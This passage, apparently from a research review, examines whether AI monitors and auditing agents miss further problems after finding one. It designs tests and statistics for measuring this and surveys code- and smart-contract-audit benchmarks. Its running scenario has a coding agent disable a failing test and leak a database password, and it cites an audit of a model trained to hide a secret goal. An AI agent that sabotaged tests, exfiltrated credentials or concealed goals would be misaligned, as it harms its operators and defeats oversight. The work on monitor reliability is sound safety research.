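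Software documentation comes closer to an audit, because one change to a program can make several pages wrong. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,267 documentation changes by seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 30.1% of them, the agent edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. This closely resembles satisfaction of search, but the study had no matched cases in which the first page needed no change, so we can't tell from this figure whether finding one page made the agents miss the others.

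#### Answering before the evidence is in

Another way to study stopping is to ask whether an agent had enough evidence when it answered. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench to do this in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* A grading model judged whether the search results at each turn were clear and sufficient. The researchers called an answer overconfident if the agent gave it without seeing any results that were both.

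An appendix is the only place where the paper reports that trained agents answered overconfidently in 76.5% of runs. This conflicts with the main results, in which the rate is 63.1% for the original model and 35.3% for agents trained by reinforcement learning. None of the four trained agents is above 46.1% in the paper's breakdown. Shao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which may come from counting a different set of runs. The 35.3% figure is safer to cite because the paper defines it precisely. By that measure, training made agents less likely to answer prematurely.

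SeekBench provides little evidence about whether monitors find a second problem. Its agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, and it measures whether evidence supports the answer given, so a report of only the disabled test would count as well supported even if it missed a second problem.

Quitting early is a poor comparison for a monitor that receives the whole log at once, because only its written reasoning can end early, and the length of that reasoning is a poor guide to whether it is still looking. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. One small model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer at some point on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Each question had one answer, so the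 result may not apply to tasks that ask for a list of problems. It does mean that several more paragraphs of reasoning after a first finding aren't good evidence that the monitor kept looking.

### Priming: earlier text steers later text

A monitor generates each word from the text so far, including everything it has already written. Once it has written that the coding agent disabled a failing test, it should be more likely to keep writing about tests. It might then check every other change to the test files and pay little attention to the database connection. Players in the luggage game missed more second items when the two items were different, and a monitor should likewise miss more second problems when they differ in kind from the first.

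Search agents sometimes stick with an early idea. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes an agent that linked a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without evidence. It kept collecting facts about them even after retrieving facts that contradicted the question. This case is one of 100 that the researchers selected because search quality and answer correctness did not match, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

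*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved. It counted a piece of evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of being retrieved. Four models used between 25% and 32% of the evidence, and mostly based new searches on their own hypotheses. This resembles the radiologists who looked at an abnormality for seconds without reporting it. However, the models' hypotheses did not come from an earlier correct finding, and the paper did not compare these agents with agents that had no hypothesis.

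*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, November 2026) tested the influence of an earlier answer more directly. It gave four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) logic puzzles with several correct solutions. In the main version, a model had to assign five items to five values, using facts such as which values an item could not take. The facts allowed two, four or six solutions, and the prompt said any of them was acceptable.

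On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most frequent solution made up 58–72% of its valid answers over 32 attempts, compared with about 26% if it had chosen evenly. This was often the solution that a simple procedure would reach first by filling in the item with the fewest remaining options and trying values in the order listed. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values, the share of answers matching the solution this procedure would now reach first rose by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models.

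When the researchers added facts that ruled out every solution but one, the models found the remaining one 95–100% of the time on average, however rarely they had offered it before. Hou and Tang then left an earlier answer in the conversation and asked one of the models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, again. The model became 15 points more likely to repeat the earlier answer if it was the model's usual one, and 33 points more likely if it was one of the alternatives. Its success at finding the other solutions from added facts changed by less than one point. Because the earlier answer changed what the model offered but not what it could find, the result is closer to the radiologists who became reluctant to report than to those who could no longer tell an abnormality from normal tissue.

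If monitors behave in the same way, asking them whether anything left the company's network should lead them to the password, even after the disabled test has dominated the report. Changing the order of the files might also lead them to different problems, since randomising how the puzzle was presented spread the models' answers more evenly. But the puzzles were very different from an audit. A model needed only one solution, so it was right to stop at the first, whereas a monitor should report every problem. The puzzles were also short, with nothing to open or overlook. And the added facts were strong hints about the solution the model was missing, but an auditor usually can't give hints about a problem nobody has found.

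Priming in text may not work as it does in people, for two reasons. First, it could last longer. In the theory that Adamo and colleagues favour, the mental picture of the first target fades, so people who keep searching recover. A monitor's first finding stays in its text word for word, so it could influence the rest of the pass. Second, a first finding could *raise* recall for a second problem, even one of a different kind. Once a monitor has written that an agent disabled a test, its text contains evidence that this agent breaks rules, which may make the monitor more likely to flag the strange network request.

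### Depletion: limits that look like tiredness

A model's parameters are the same at the thousandth line of a log as at the first, so it doesn't tire. Nor does recognising one problem reduce its attention for the next half second, as it can in people. The human explanation based on attention or memory therefore has no exact counterpart in models, but practical limits on a model can have a similar effect.

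The most important limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When a long run approaches this limit, many systems replace the earlier material with a summary. Databricks tested this with the version of KARL trained only on single-answer questions. It scored 57% when it wrote its own summaries, 46% when the original, untrained model wrote them, and 39% with no summaries. A poor summary can evidently lose what the agent needs. If a monitor's summary records the disabled test but describes everything else as routine setup, the monitor may no longer have the line where the agent read the password from a settings file when it reaches the request that sent the password out.

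Notes and summaries can also change when an agent stops. When Liu and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model a running notebook and kept only the most recent turns in full, its runs on company accounts shortened from about 28 turns to 18, and the accuracy of its final reports fell from 31% to 25%. On the wearable-sensor data, its runs lengthened and its reports improved slightly. Apparent early quitting may therefore be a side effect of how a system manages memory.

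A cap on turns has a more predictable effect. In OpenRouter's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with one search provider gave complete lists 42.7% of the time with one turn, 59.4% with five and 73.6% with 25. If a monitor with 25 turns spends ten confirming that the agent disabled the test, it has 15 left for everything else. This comes closest to the human theory because the first finding uses up turns that the monitor could have spent looking for other problems. A limit on report length could work the same way if a detailed account of the first problem leaves little room for others.

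The person running the audit can usually raise these limits, which sets them apart from human depletion. They also affect monitors that have found nothing, since a long stretch of harmless commands fills a context window just as a disabled test does. A fair test would compare files of equal length with and without the disabled test, and keep the password in the same place in both, because a problem's position in a long file may affect whether a monitor reports it.

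### Predictions that a test could refute

In the table, the "first problem" is one the monitor has found. The comparison is with a matched case without that problem, unless noted otherwise in the row.

| Explanation | Prediction for an AI monitor | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | The monitor opens less of the remaining material after finding the first problem. | It opens just as much. |
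| Quitting early | The extra misses are mostly in material the monitor never opened. | They are mostly in passages it had read. |
| Quitting early, learned from single-answer tasks | The loss is larger in a model trained on single answers than in the same model trained on complete lists. | Both lose the same amount. |
| Priming | Misses rise more when the two problems differ in kind than when they are alike. | The kind of problem makes no difference, or unlike problems are easier to find. |
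| Priming that affects only what the monitor volunteers | A direct question about the missed kind of problem recovers it as often as in the matched case. | The monitor misses it more often even when asked. |
| Depletion through limits | Harmless material that uses as much text and as many turns as the first problem causes as many misses. | Only a real first problem causes them. |
| Depletion through limits | The extra misses shrink when the monitor has more turns and a larger context window. | They stay the same. |

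## How to test whether a first finding causes a second miss

Testing any of these predictions requires measuring how much a first finding lowers recall, and the most natural measure exaggerates the loss. A tester might take logs that contain both the disabled test and the password leak, keep the runs in which the monitor found the test first, and compare how often it then found the leak with its recall on logs where the leak is the only problem. Psychologists have usually measured second misses this way, using a formula that Becker and colleagues trace to Biggs's *Getting satisfied with "satisfaction of search"* (2017).

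### A deficit created by the formula

Becker and colleagues show the error with an example that fits the password log. Suppose a monitor reports the leak in 65% of logs where it is the only problem, and the disabled test in 90% of logs where that is the only problem. Suppose also that finding one doesn't affect finding the other. In logs with both problems, the monitor will find both 58.5% of the time (0.65 × 0.90) and only the disabled test 31.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.35).

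When the monitor finds both the test and the leak, it sometimes finds the leak first. If it finds the test first in 80% of those runs, it finds the test and then the leak in 46.8% of all runs (0.585 × 0.80). The usual formula then gives 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.315), about 0.60. (The paper rounds this to 0.59.) The monitor seems to have lost five points of recall after finding the test, although we assumed it lost none.

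The loss appears because the formula leaves out the runs in which the monitor found the leak first, all of which are successes. It keeps every run in which the monitor found the test and missed the leak.

The size of the error depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the monitor's recall for the leak when it is the only problem, and *r* the share of double finds in which the test came first. If the first finding has no effect, the usual formula should give

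*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

and not *p*. The monitor's recall for the disabled test cancels out. With *p* at 65%, the false deficit is 5 points when *r* is 80% and 17 points when *r* is 50%. Two problems that are equally easy to find will turn up in either order about half the time, so a tester who carefully matched them for difficulty would make the error worse.

The correction is to compare the observed rate with this expected value. The tester can take *r* from the two-problem cases or estimate it from the single-problem cases. To estimate it, the tester pairs each of the searcher's times for finding A with each of its times for finding B and counts how often A took longer.

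This correction made the effect disappear in two data sets, both from experiments by Becker and colleagues, with 59 students in total. When compared with the corrected expectation, the data were at least 4.5 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

Their third data set came from *How to correctly put the "subsequent" in subsequent search miss errors* (Adamo, Cox and colleagues, 2019), which tried to remove the same bias through its experimental design. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the targets left over are harder than average, and comparing them with all single targets is unfair. The researchers therefore built displays in sets of three. One display had two Ts, and each of the other two was a copy in which an L replaced one of the Ts. Sixty students each searched 99 of these sets. When a student found the dark T first, the researchers compared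 performance on the remaining pale T with performance on the copy that had only the pale T. This reduced the measured deficit for pale Ts only slightly, from 19.0 points to 16.9.

Matching displays like this is a full correction only if the display determines how hard a target is to find, and mostly it doesn't. In about 28% of the two-target displays, students found the pale T before the dark one. Becker and colleagues found that in more than half of those displays, the pale T was not the quicker one to find in the single-target copies. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by showing people the same displays twice (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024). On a scale where 0 means misses are pure chance and 1 means people miss the same targets every time, the average was 0.20 for isolated Ts and 0.30 for Ts in crowded clusters.

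About half of the effect in the matched data remained with the corrected formula. Cohen's *d*, which measures the size of an effect relative to the variation between people, was 1.63 by the usual calculation, 1.50 with matched displays, and 0.95 or 0.79 after the correction, depending on how the researchers estimated *r*.

For a first pass, Becker and colleagues recommend a simpler comparison, which also suits AI monitors best. The tester compares recall for the leak in matched cases with and without the disabled test, counting every detection of the leak regardless of which problem the monitor found first. Because the comparison excludes no runs, the order of discovery can't bias it. It does understate the effect of a first finding, since it includes runs in which the monitor found the leak first or never found the disabled test. It still showed a clear loss of recall in the 2019 data, but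 none in the other two experiments.

### Four versions of every log

To make this comparison for a monitor, a tester needs each log in four versions.

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | How often the monitor reports a leak or a disabled test that isn't there |
| Leak only | Recall for the leak alone |
| Disabled test only | Recall for the test alone, and false reports of a leak when the test is present |
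| Both | Recall for each problem in the presence of the other |

The main result is the difference in recall for the leak between the "leak only" and "both" versions. The same logs also give the reverse comparison, which shows whether the leak makes the monitor miss the disabled test.

The tester should replace each removed problem with something harmless of the same length. In the version without the leak, the agent sends the same request to the same server, but without the password. In the version without the disabled test, the agent runs the test. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that recall falls as files contain more flaws. Without such controls, a fall like this can't show whether the earlier findings caused the later misses.

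Within one set of four, each problem stays in the same place. Across sets, the tester should place the problems at random, with the disabled test before the leak in half of the logs and after it in the rest. Reporting the two halves separately is useful because a monitor that reads from the top and stops after its first finding should miss leaks that come after the disabled test, but not leaks that come before it.

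The two versions without a leak show whether the monitor has become worse at recognising leaks or only more reluctant to report them. Suppose it wrongly reports a leak in 10% of logs with neither problem and in 5% of logs with only the disabled test. If it also catches a smaller share of real leaks when the test is disabled, it has probably raised its threshold for reporting leaks, as the tired radiologists did when an X-ray contained a nodule. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) uses half of this design. In its paired evaluation, a code auditor gets credit only if it reports the flaw in the original function and doesn't report it in the repaired one.

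Tests of an AI monitor can skip some precautions that human experiments need. Adamo and colleagues spread the three versions of each display over different parts of the session so that students wouldn't recognise them. They also worried that students might learn to expect one target, because single-target displays outnumbered the others two to one, and suggested adding two-target displays to even out the numbers. A monitor that starts every run afresh can't recognise a log from an earlier run or learn the proportions, so the tester only has to use one log per session and make sure no memory carries over.

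An easier test would be to ask for a count of the problems. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested Claude and GPT-5.5 by having them count the Ts in a display. If finding some Ts made the models miss others, they should have undercounted, and by more as the number of Ts rose. Their average error was indistinguishable from zero, and they wrote longer reasoning when there were more Ts. This is some evidence against a general second-miss effect in these models. But an overlooked T and an L mistaken for a T cancel out in a count. The request to count Ts also specifies exactly what to look for and implies that there may be several, while a monitor usually gets neither hint.

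### How many logs the test needs

Suppose the monitor finds the leak in 80% of 200 logs where it is the only problem, and in 70% of 200 different logs that also contain the disabled test. The difference is 10 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 8 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anything from 2 points to 18. With 100 logs of each kind the margin would be 12 points, and the same result would be compatible with no loss at all.

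A tester should calculate how many logs the test needs before building any. If the true drop is from 80% to 70%, a test with 200 logs of each kind has only about a 64% chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 290 logs of each kind. If the drop is only from 80% to 75%, an 80% chance takes nearly 1,100 of each kind. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for these numbers.

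Pairing reduces these numbers. The leak is easier to spot in some logs than in others, so with two separate sets of logs, one set may get more of the hard ones by chance. When both recall figures come from versions of the same logs, these differences largely cancel out. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, in general, the more strongly the two sets of scores are correlated across cases, the smaller the standard error of the difference.

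Say the tester uses 200 logs, each in both versions. The monitor finds the leak in both versions of 130 logs and in neither version of 30. It finds the leak in another 30 logs only when the leak is alone, and in 10 only when the disabled test is also present. Recall is still 80% with the leak alone and 70% with both problems, but only the 40 logs with different results contribute to the difference. The margin of error falls from 8 points to 6, even though the test uses half as many underlying logs.

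Running each version several times helps further, because a monitor may catch a leak on one run and miss it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this run-to-run noise from noise caused by the choice of questions, and finds that run-to-run noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

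Repeating runs helps only up to a point, however. In Miller's example, with a single set of questions ranging evenly from impossible to certain, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per log, only adding more logs will reduce the variance much further.

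Five runs on each of 200 logs do not give 1,000 independent results, because the monitor may miss a well-hidden leak every time. People can also miss the same faint target repeatedly. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 volunteers saw every display twice. They missed a T both times on 17.8% of displays with one high-contrast and one low-contrast T, but on only 4.8% of displays with two high-contrast Ts. The tester should therefore average the runs for each version of a log, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the 200 differences. For one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping understated the standard error by a factor of three.

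Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, to remove run-to-run noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under study. For example, a monitor might find the leak in a log 60% of the time when the leak is the only problem and 45% of the time when the disabled test is also present. With the randomness removed, those rates might become 100% and 0%, which would make a modest effect look total.

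*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is about whether a model's tendencies change over time, but two of its safeguards are worth copying here. The first is a null test, which compares two samples taken under identical conditions. The tester would run the "leak only" version twice and treat the second batch as if it were the "both" version. If significant differences appear more often than chance allows, the procedure is flawed. The second is a positive control, a change that is known to have an effect. A tight limit on the monitor's turns should lower its recall. If the experiment can't detect that drop, a finding that the disabled test has no effect can't be trusted.

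A tester who wants to show that a monitor is unaffected should also decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. If the margin of error is 8 points, a measured difference of zero is still compatible with a loss of 8 points.

### Found, or only present

If the four versions show that the disabled test lowers recall for the leak, the cause could still be the test's presence in the log rather than the monitor's reporting of it. The test might lead the monitor to focus on irrelevant parts of the log, even if the monitor never reports the test.

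The runs in which the monitor reported the test may be its more thorough ones, and a thorough run is also more likely to find the leak. Looking only at those runs could therefore hide a real drop in leak detection caused by the first finding.

The bias in the usual formula returns if the analysis uses only the runs in which the monitor found the test first, and correcting for it requires knowing the order of discovery. People in a laboratory click on each target as they find it, but a monitor's written list doesn't record that order. If the monitor receives the whole log at once, it has processed every line before it writes its first finding, and it may then list the findings by severity or by their place in the log. Some systems also rearrange findings before anyone sees them. For example, the auditor in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* merges overlapping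 suspicions into one finding. An agent's record of commands shows when it opened each passage, but not when it recognised what was there.

A better approach is to decide at random which runs begin with a finding. Every run uses the version of the log with both problems. In half of the runs, the monitor's notes already list the disabled test as a finding. In the other half, the notes contain an equally long entry about something harmless. In both cases, the monitor is told to report anything else that is wrong. If recall for the leak is lower when the notes list the disabled test, by more than chance would explain, the recorded finding caused the difference.

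In some of the runs without the note, the monitor will find the disabled test on its own, which makes the two halves more alike. If it does so 20% of the time, the note adds a finding in only 80% of runs. A measured drop of 8 points would then imply a drop of about 10 points in those runs (8 / 0.8), if the note has no effect in the rest. The experiment therefore works better with a first problem that the monitor rarely finds unaided than with an obvious one.

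A monitor that is given a finding rather than making one uses no turns confirming it, so if recall doesn't drop, that is evidence against priming by earlier text but not against depletion of limited resources such as turns. The note might also make the monitor more suspicious of the coding agent in general. A third group of runs could help separate these influences by mentioning the disabled test as background information instead of listing it as a finding.

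### Faults that can imitate the effect or hide it

A planted problem may actually be harmless. If the password in the log is an obvious placeholder, or the outside server belongs to the company, a monitor is right to ignore the request, and the tester will wrongly record a miss. Editing a log can also introduce a contradiction that a monitor might notice instead of the planted problem, such as when the agent disables a test at step 40 and the same test passes at step 90. Someone who didn't build the logs should check all four versions before the monitor sees them, and discard the whole set if one version is faulty.

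Logs and code taken from real projects also contain problems that nobody planted. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each on a search for vulnerabilities. After duplicates were removed and the reports reviewed, 265 distinct security flaws and 511 other bugs remained. In material like that, the "leak only" version contains many problems besides the leak. The monitor may already have several findings before it reaches the leak, with or without the disabled test, and the comparison will then understate the effect. A few passes by different models over the "neither" version will reveal some of these extra problems.

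The two problems may also affect each other directly. Suppose the test the agent disabled checks outgoing requests for passwords. A monitor that looks into why the agent disabled it will find the leak, and recall will rise for a reason unrelated to how the monitor searches. In other logs, the first problem might remove an error message that would have pointed to the second. Using many different pairs of problems limits the effect of any one unusual pair on the result.

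Limits on the report are easier to overlook. If the prompt asks for the most serious problem, a monitor that finds both will report only one, and its recall for the other will collapse only in the "both" version. Asking for important findings only, or setting a maximum number of items, can have the same effect less visibly. The tester should remove such limits or, if the monitor will have them in real use, run the test with and without them. If the loss disappears without the limit, the report format caused it and is easy to fix.

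Finally, the grading can produce or conceal second misses. Some graders count a log as a success if any finding matches any planted problem. If the monitor catches the leak 80% of the time and the disabled test 90% of the time, and neither affects the other, such a grader would score the "both" version at 98% (1 − 0.2 × 0.1). The monitor would seem to do better with two problems, and missing one would never lower its score if it found the other.

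Other graders match each finding to only one problem. If the monitor reports in a single finding that the agent disabled a test and sent the database password to an outside server, the grader gives credit for the disabled test and records the leak as missed. This mistake can happen only when both problems are present, so it looks like a second-miss effect. To avoid both errors, the grader should check for each planted problem whether anything in the report describes it, without knowing which version of the log the report came from.

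## What AI agents have missed in audits of code and of models

Published audits by AI agents rarely include these controls, but they do show how many of the known problems the agents reported, and some show what happened to the rest.

OpenAI described early stopping most directly when it introduced EVMbench in February 2026. It reported that agents searching smart contracts for vulnerabilities "sometimes stop after identifying a single issue" instead of auditing all of the code.

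### Smart contracts with several known flaws

EVMbench draws on 40 past audits, each with its own code repository. Researchers who have used it count 120 serious vulnerabilities, an average of three per repository, though OpenAI's page lists 117. An agent reads the code and writes a report, and a grading model checks whether the report describes each known vulnerability.

In another part of EVMbench, agents attack the contracts and try to take their funds. They did better at this than at auditing, and OpenAI points out that the attacker has an explicit goal, which is to keep trying until the money is gone. An attacker can check the balance to see whether it has finished, whereas an auditor has no such signal that vulnerabilities remain.

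OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of audits that ended after one issue, or how long agents kept searching when they found nothing. An agent that reads ten files, reports one vulnerability and stops might have stopped after ten files even if it had found none.

Agents missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities in the detection tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original tests, scoring 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested 26 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that lets a model open files and run commands). Claude Opus 4.6 came first again, finding 57 of the 120 vulnerabilities, or 47.5%.

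Peng and colleagues also counted the repositories in which each agent found at least one known vulnerability, and these counts allow a rough check for early stopping. An agent that usually stops after one find will have its finds scattered across many repositories, one in each. An agent that keeps going will find two or three in some repositories and none in others. Suppose that every repository contains three vulnerabilities, and that the agent has the same chance *p* of finding each one, whatever else it has found. It should then find something in

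40 × (1 − (1 − *p*)³)

repositories. For an agent that finds 27 of the 120, *p* is 22.5% and the expected number is about 21.

| Agent | Known vulnerabilities found (of 120) | Repositories with at least one find (of 40) | Repositories expected if one find doesn't affect the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 30 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium effort, multi-agent) | 27 | 22 | 21 |
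| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 16 | 17 |

The GPT-5.3-Codex agent found exactly one known vulnerability in at least 17 of the 22 repositories where it found anything. This pattern could come from stopping after the first find, but an agent with the same low recall and no tendency to stop would have produced almost the same numbers. The other three agents found something in slightly fewer repositories than expected, which is the opposite of what early stopping would cause.

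This check could still miss a modest tendency to stop early, because some repositories are much harder than others. All 26 agents succeeded on one repository, while none found either of the two vulnerabilities in another. These differences concentrate an agent's finds in the easy repositories, which could cancel out the scattering that stopping early would produce. The check is also limited because the number of vulnerabilities varies between repositories and most agents ran only once.

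Peng and colleagues examined some repositories in detail, and the misses there have explanations other than stopping early. One repository, from the lending project Abracadabra, contains four serious vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that an attacker could manipulate a price and traced a separate flaw through a chain of calls between contracts, so it kept looking after its first find. It missed a rounding error, but so did every other agent. In the repository where no agent found anything, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the vulnerable mechanism as secure. It had examined the right part of the code but misjudged it, so searching the rest for longer wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

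Peng and colleagues also tested eight agents on 22 real attacks, each of which exploited a single vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 vulnerabilities for which its report could be graded, or 65%, compared with 47.5% on EVMbench. The two sets contain different code, so this difference does not establish that agents miss more when the same code has several vulnerabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools also did worse on the single vulnerabilities (30.0%) than on EVMbench (37.5%).

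Some of the misses on EVMbench may be correct judgements. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the most recent audits in the benchmark and concluded that at least four of the listed vulnerabilities can't be exploited. One of them supposedly lets a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the code blocks the second cancellation. An agent that reported every other listed vulnerability in that repository and rightly left this one out would seem to have stopped too soon. But four wrong entries can change a score by at most 3.3 points. OpenZeppelin also warned that the models had probably been trained on many of the published audit reports, which could raise their recall without making them more thorough.

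### Newer agents report more and still miss about half

Detection scores have risen since then. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports 67% recall for the company's own auditing tool, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.6.

*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes the most recent comparison. The security firm Dedaub set aside its own reports on eight past audits and had AI agents audit the same code. Six of the audits covered contracts in Solidity, a common language for smart contracts, and Dedaub's auditors had reported 22 serious bugs in them. The median agent found 45% of these bugs, up from 23% in June, and the best purpose-built agent found 60%.

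These agents don't stop after one finding. Dedaub examined each agent's ten most severe findings per audit. On average, 4.5 of them matched bugs in the human report, and about one more was a serious bug that the human auditors had missed. The agents found 16 such missed bugs across the eight projects.

The agents mostly missed less severe bugs. Across all eight audits, at least one agent found 6 of the 8 critical bugs and 11 of the 14 high-severity ones, but only 15 of the 39 medium-severity ones. According to Mansouri, the medium-severity bugs that agents still miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's specification.

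In some of the radiology experiments, obvious abnormalities seemed to make readers miss subtler ones. A critical bug could have the same effect on an agent. But a subtle bug is harder to find even when it is the only one, and Dedaub had no versions of the code with the critical bugs removed for comparison. Each agent ran only once, and with 61 serious bugs, finding or missing one changes the overall percentage by more than 1.5 points.

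Mansouri compares an audit with a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty hunter only has to find *some* serious bug, and AI agents can already do a lot of that work. An auditor has to find as many bugs as possible in one project and then judge whether it is ready for use. Agents trained mostly on tasks with a single right answer have had more practice at bounty hunting than at auditing.

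### Code that agents don't examine

An agent can report several findings and still leave much of the code unexamined. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 repositories, each with one known logic vulnerability. Such vulnerabilities are often missing rules. In one example, a function lets a user change a timeout without checking whether that user has read-only access. Every line of the function is correct, so an auditor will notice the omission only by knowing that similar functions make the check.

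Claude Opus 4.8, exploring the repositories on its own, found 7 of the 35 vulnerabilities in at least one of three runs. Antaeus, a pipeline that ranks the functions most likely to matter and then has a model check each one, found 20. When Armillotta and colleagues gave the agent the ranked functions and let it decide how to use the list, it found 9. The list always included the vulnerable function, but according to the researchers, the agents still stopped searching early and never reached many of the functions that mattered.

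By then the agents usually had something to report. Opus 4.8 working without the list produced about seven false alarms per repository, compared with about 50 from the pipeline. The study counted every finding other than the known vulnerability as false, so some of these may have been real. A false alarm might lead an agent to stop just as a real finding might. Testing this would require comparing how much code the agents examined after different numbers of findings, which the published scores don't show.

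Stopping the search early explains only part of the difference between the agents and the pipeline. When Claude Opus 4.7 checked every listed function without information about the rest of the repository, it found only 9 vulnerabilities. Removing the pipeline's information about the surrounding code reduced the number it found from 20 to 13, and removing its summary of the whole repository reduced the number to 11. An agent that had opened every function might still have missed most of the vulnerabilities, because nothing in the function itself looked wrong.

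More structure doesn't always improve detection. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five specialised AI detectors with two general coding agents on 265 known vulnerabilities, and the general agents had the highest recall. They still struggled with complex code, which could make them miss a vulnerability whether or not they had already found another.

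### One, three, five or nine flaws in a file

*Beyond Single Bugs* comes closer to testing whether models miss further flaws after finding one, because it deliberately varies the number of flaws. The researchers had a language model plant one, three, five or nine flaws in real source files, with 1,000 files for each number in each of four programming languages. They then gave five models the whole file and a list of 25 types of flaw, and told them to identify all the types present. Because the models were given the whole file, stopping early here would mean ending the list too soon.

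Recall fell sharply as the number of flaws rose. For Llama-3.3-70B on C files, it went from 94% with one flaw to 46% with nine. *Beyond Single Bugs* describes this as models "giving up" after a few issues, but recall can fall even when a model finds more flaws in total. The table therefore multiplies recall by the number of planted flaws to show how many each model found in an average C file.

| Model | 1 planted | 3 planted | 5 planted | 9 planted |
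|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B keeps finding flaws after the first. It finds almost one more when the number of planted flaws rises from one to three, and about one and a half more when the number rises from five to nine. Each added flaw increases its count by less than the first did. Qwen2.5-32B behaves much more like a reviewer that stops after one flaw. It finds no more when two flaws are added, and it still reports only one or two when the file contains nine.

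Even Qwen2.5-32B doesn't always stop after one flaw. In Python files, it found an average of 0.5, 0.9, 2.0 and 4.0 flaws when one, three, five and nine were planted. Llama-3.3-70B's recall on Python fell from 51% with one flaw to 40% with three, then rose to 51% with five and 59% with nine. Two other models had a similar dip and recovery. The researchers suggest that several flaws together may make the models more likely to report Python problems. If so, one problem can make another easier to find.

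The fifth model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, has to be left out of the Python comparison. Its Python results are identical to its C results for every number of flaws, almost certainly because someone copied the wrong rows into the table.

The number of complete lists is also evidence against a simple stopping rule. Llama-3.3-70B named all nine flaws in 5.1% of the nine-flaw C files. If it had found each flaw independently 46% of the time, it would have named all nine in only about 0.1% of files. It evidently found nearly everything in some files and very little in others. This variation could reflect how obvious the flaws were in each file, or how well the planting had worked.

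The most serious weakness of *Beyond Single Bugs* is that it describes no check that every planted flaw was actually in the code. A model had to rewrite a file of up to 10,000 tokens so that it contained as many as nine subtle flaws and still worked. If the model left some out, every reviewer would seem to have missed them. The model would probably leave out more when asked for nine flaws than when asked for one, so failed planting could by itself make recall appear to fall as the number of flaws rises.

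The kind of flaw may also have changed as more were planted in each file. A file may have one natural place for a flaw, so by the ninth the planting model may have had to choose something obscure. Nobody used matched cases to compare recall for the same flaw planted alone and alongside others. Precision is also oddly high, at or near 100% in almost every row, although the auditing models chose from 25 types of flaw and the real code may have had faults of its own. If the scoring discarded wrong answers, the models listed more flaws than the table suggests.

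*Beyond Single Bugs* shows that some models came close to stopping at one flaw in some languages, even when told to report everything, but it doesn't show that finding the first flaw was the reason. Most of the models it tested date from 2024, and Dedaub's results suggest that newer ones list considerably more flaws.

### Audits that question a model

An agent that audits a model examines the conversations it chooses to have with that model, rather than a fixed set of files. It could always ask another question, so whenever it stops, some of the model's behavior remains unexamined.

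In 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a model that had learned to keep a goal secret. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, it identified the goal in 13% of attempts. Anthropic noted that the agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Combining the results of many separate investigations raised the success rate to 42%. The agent also had trouble keeping track of what it had learned during a long investigation, something human auditors can generally do.

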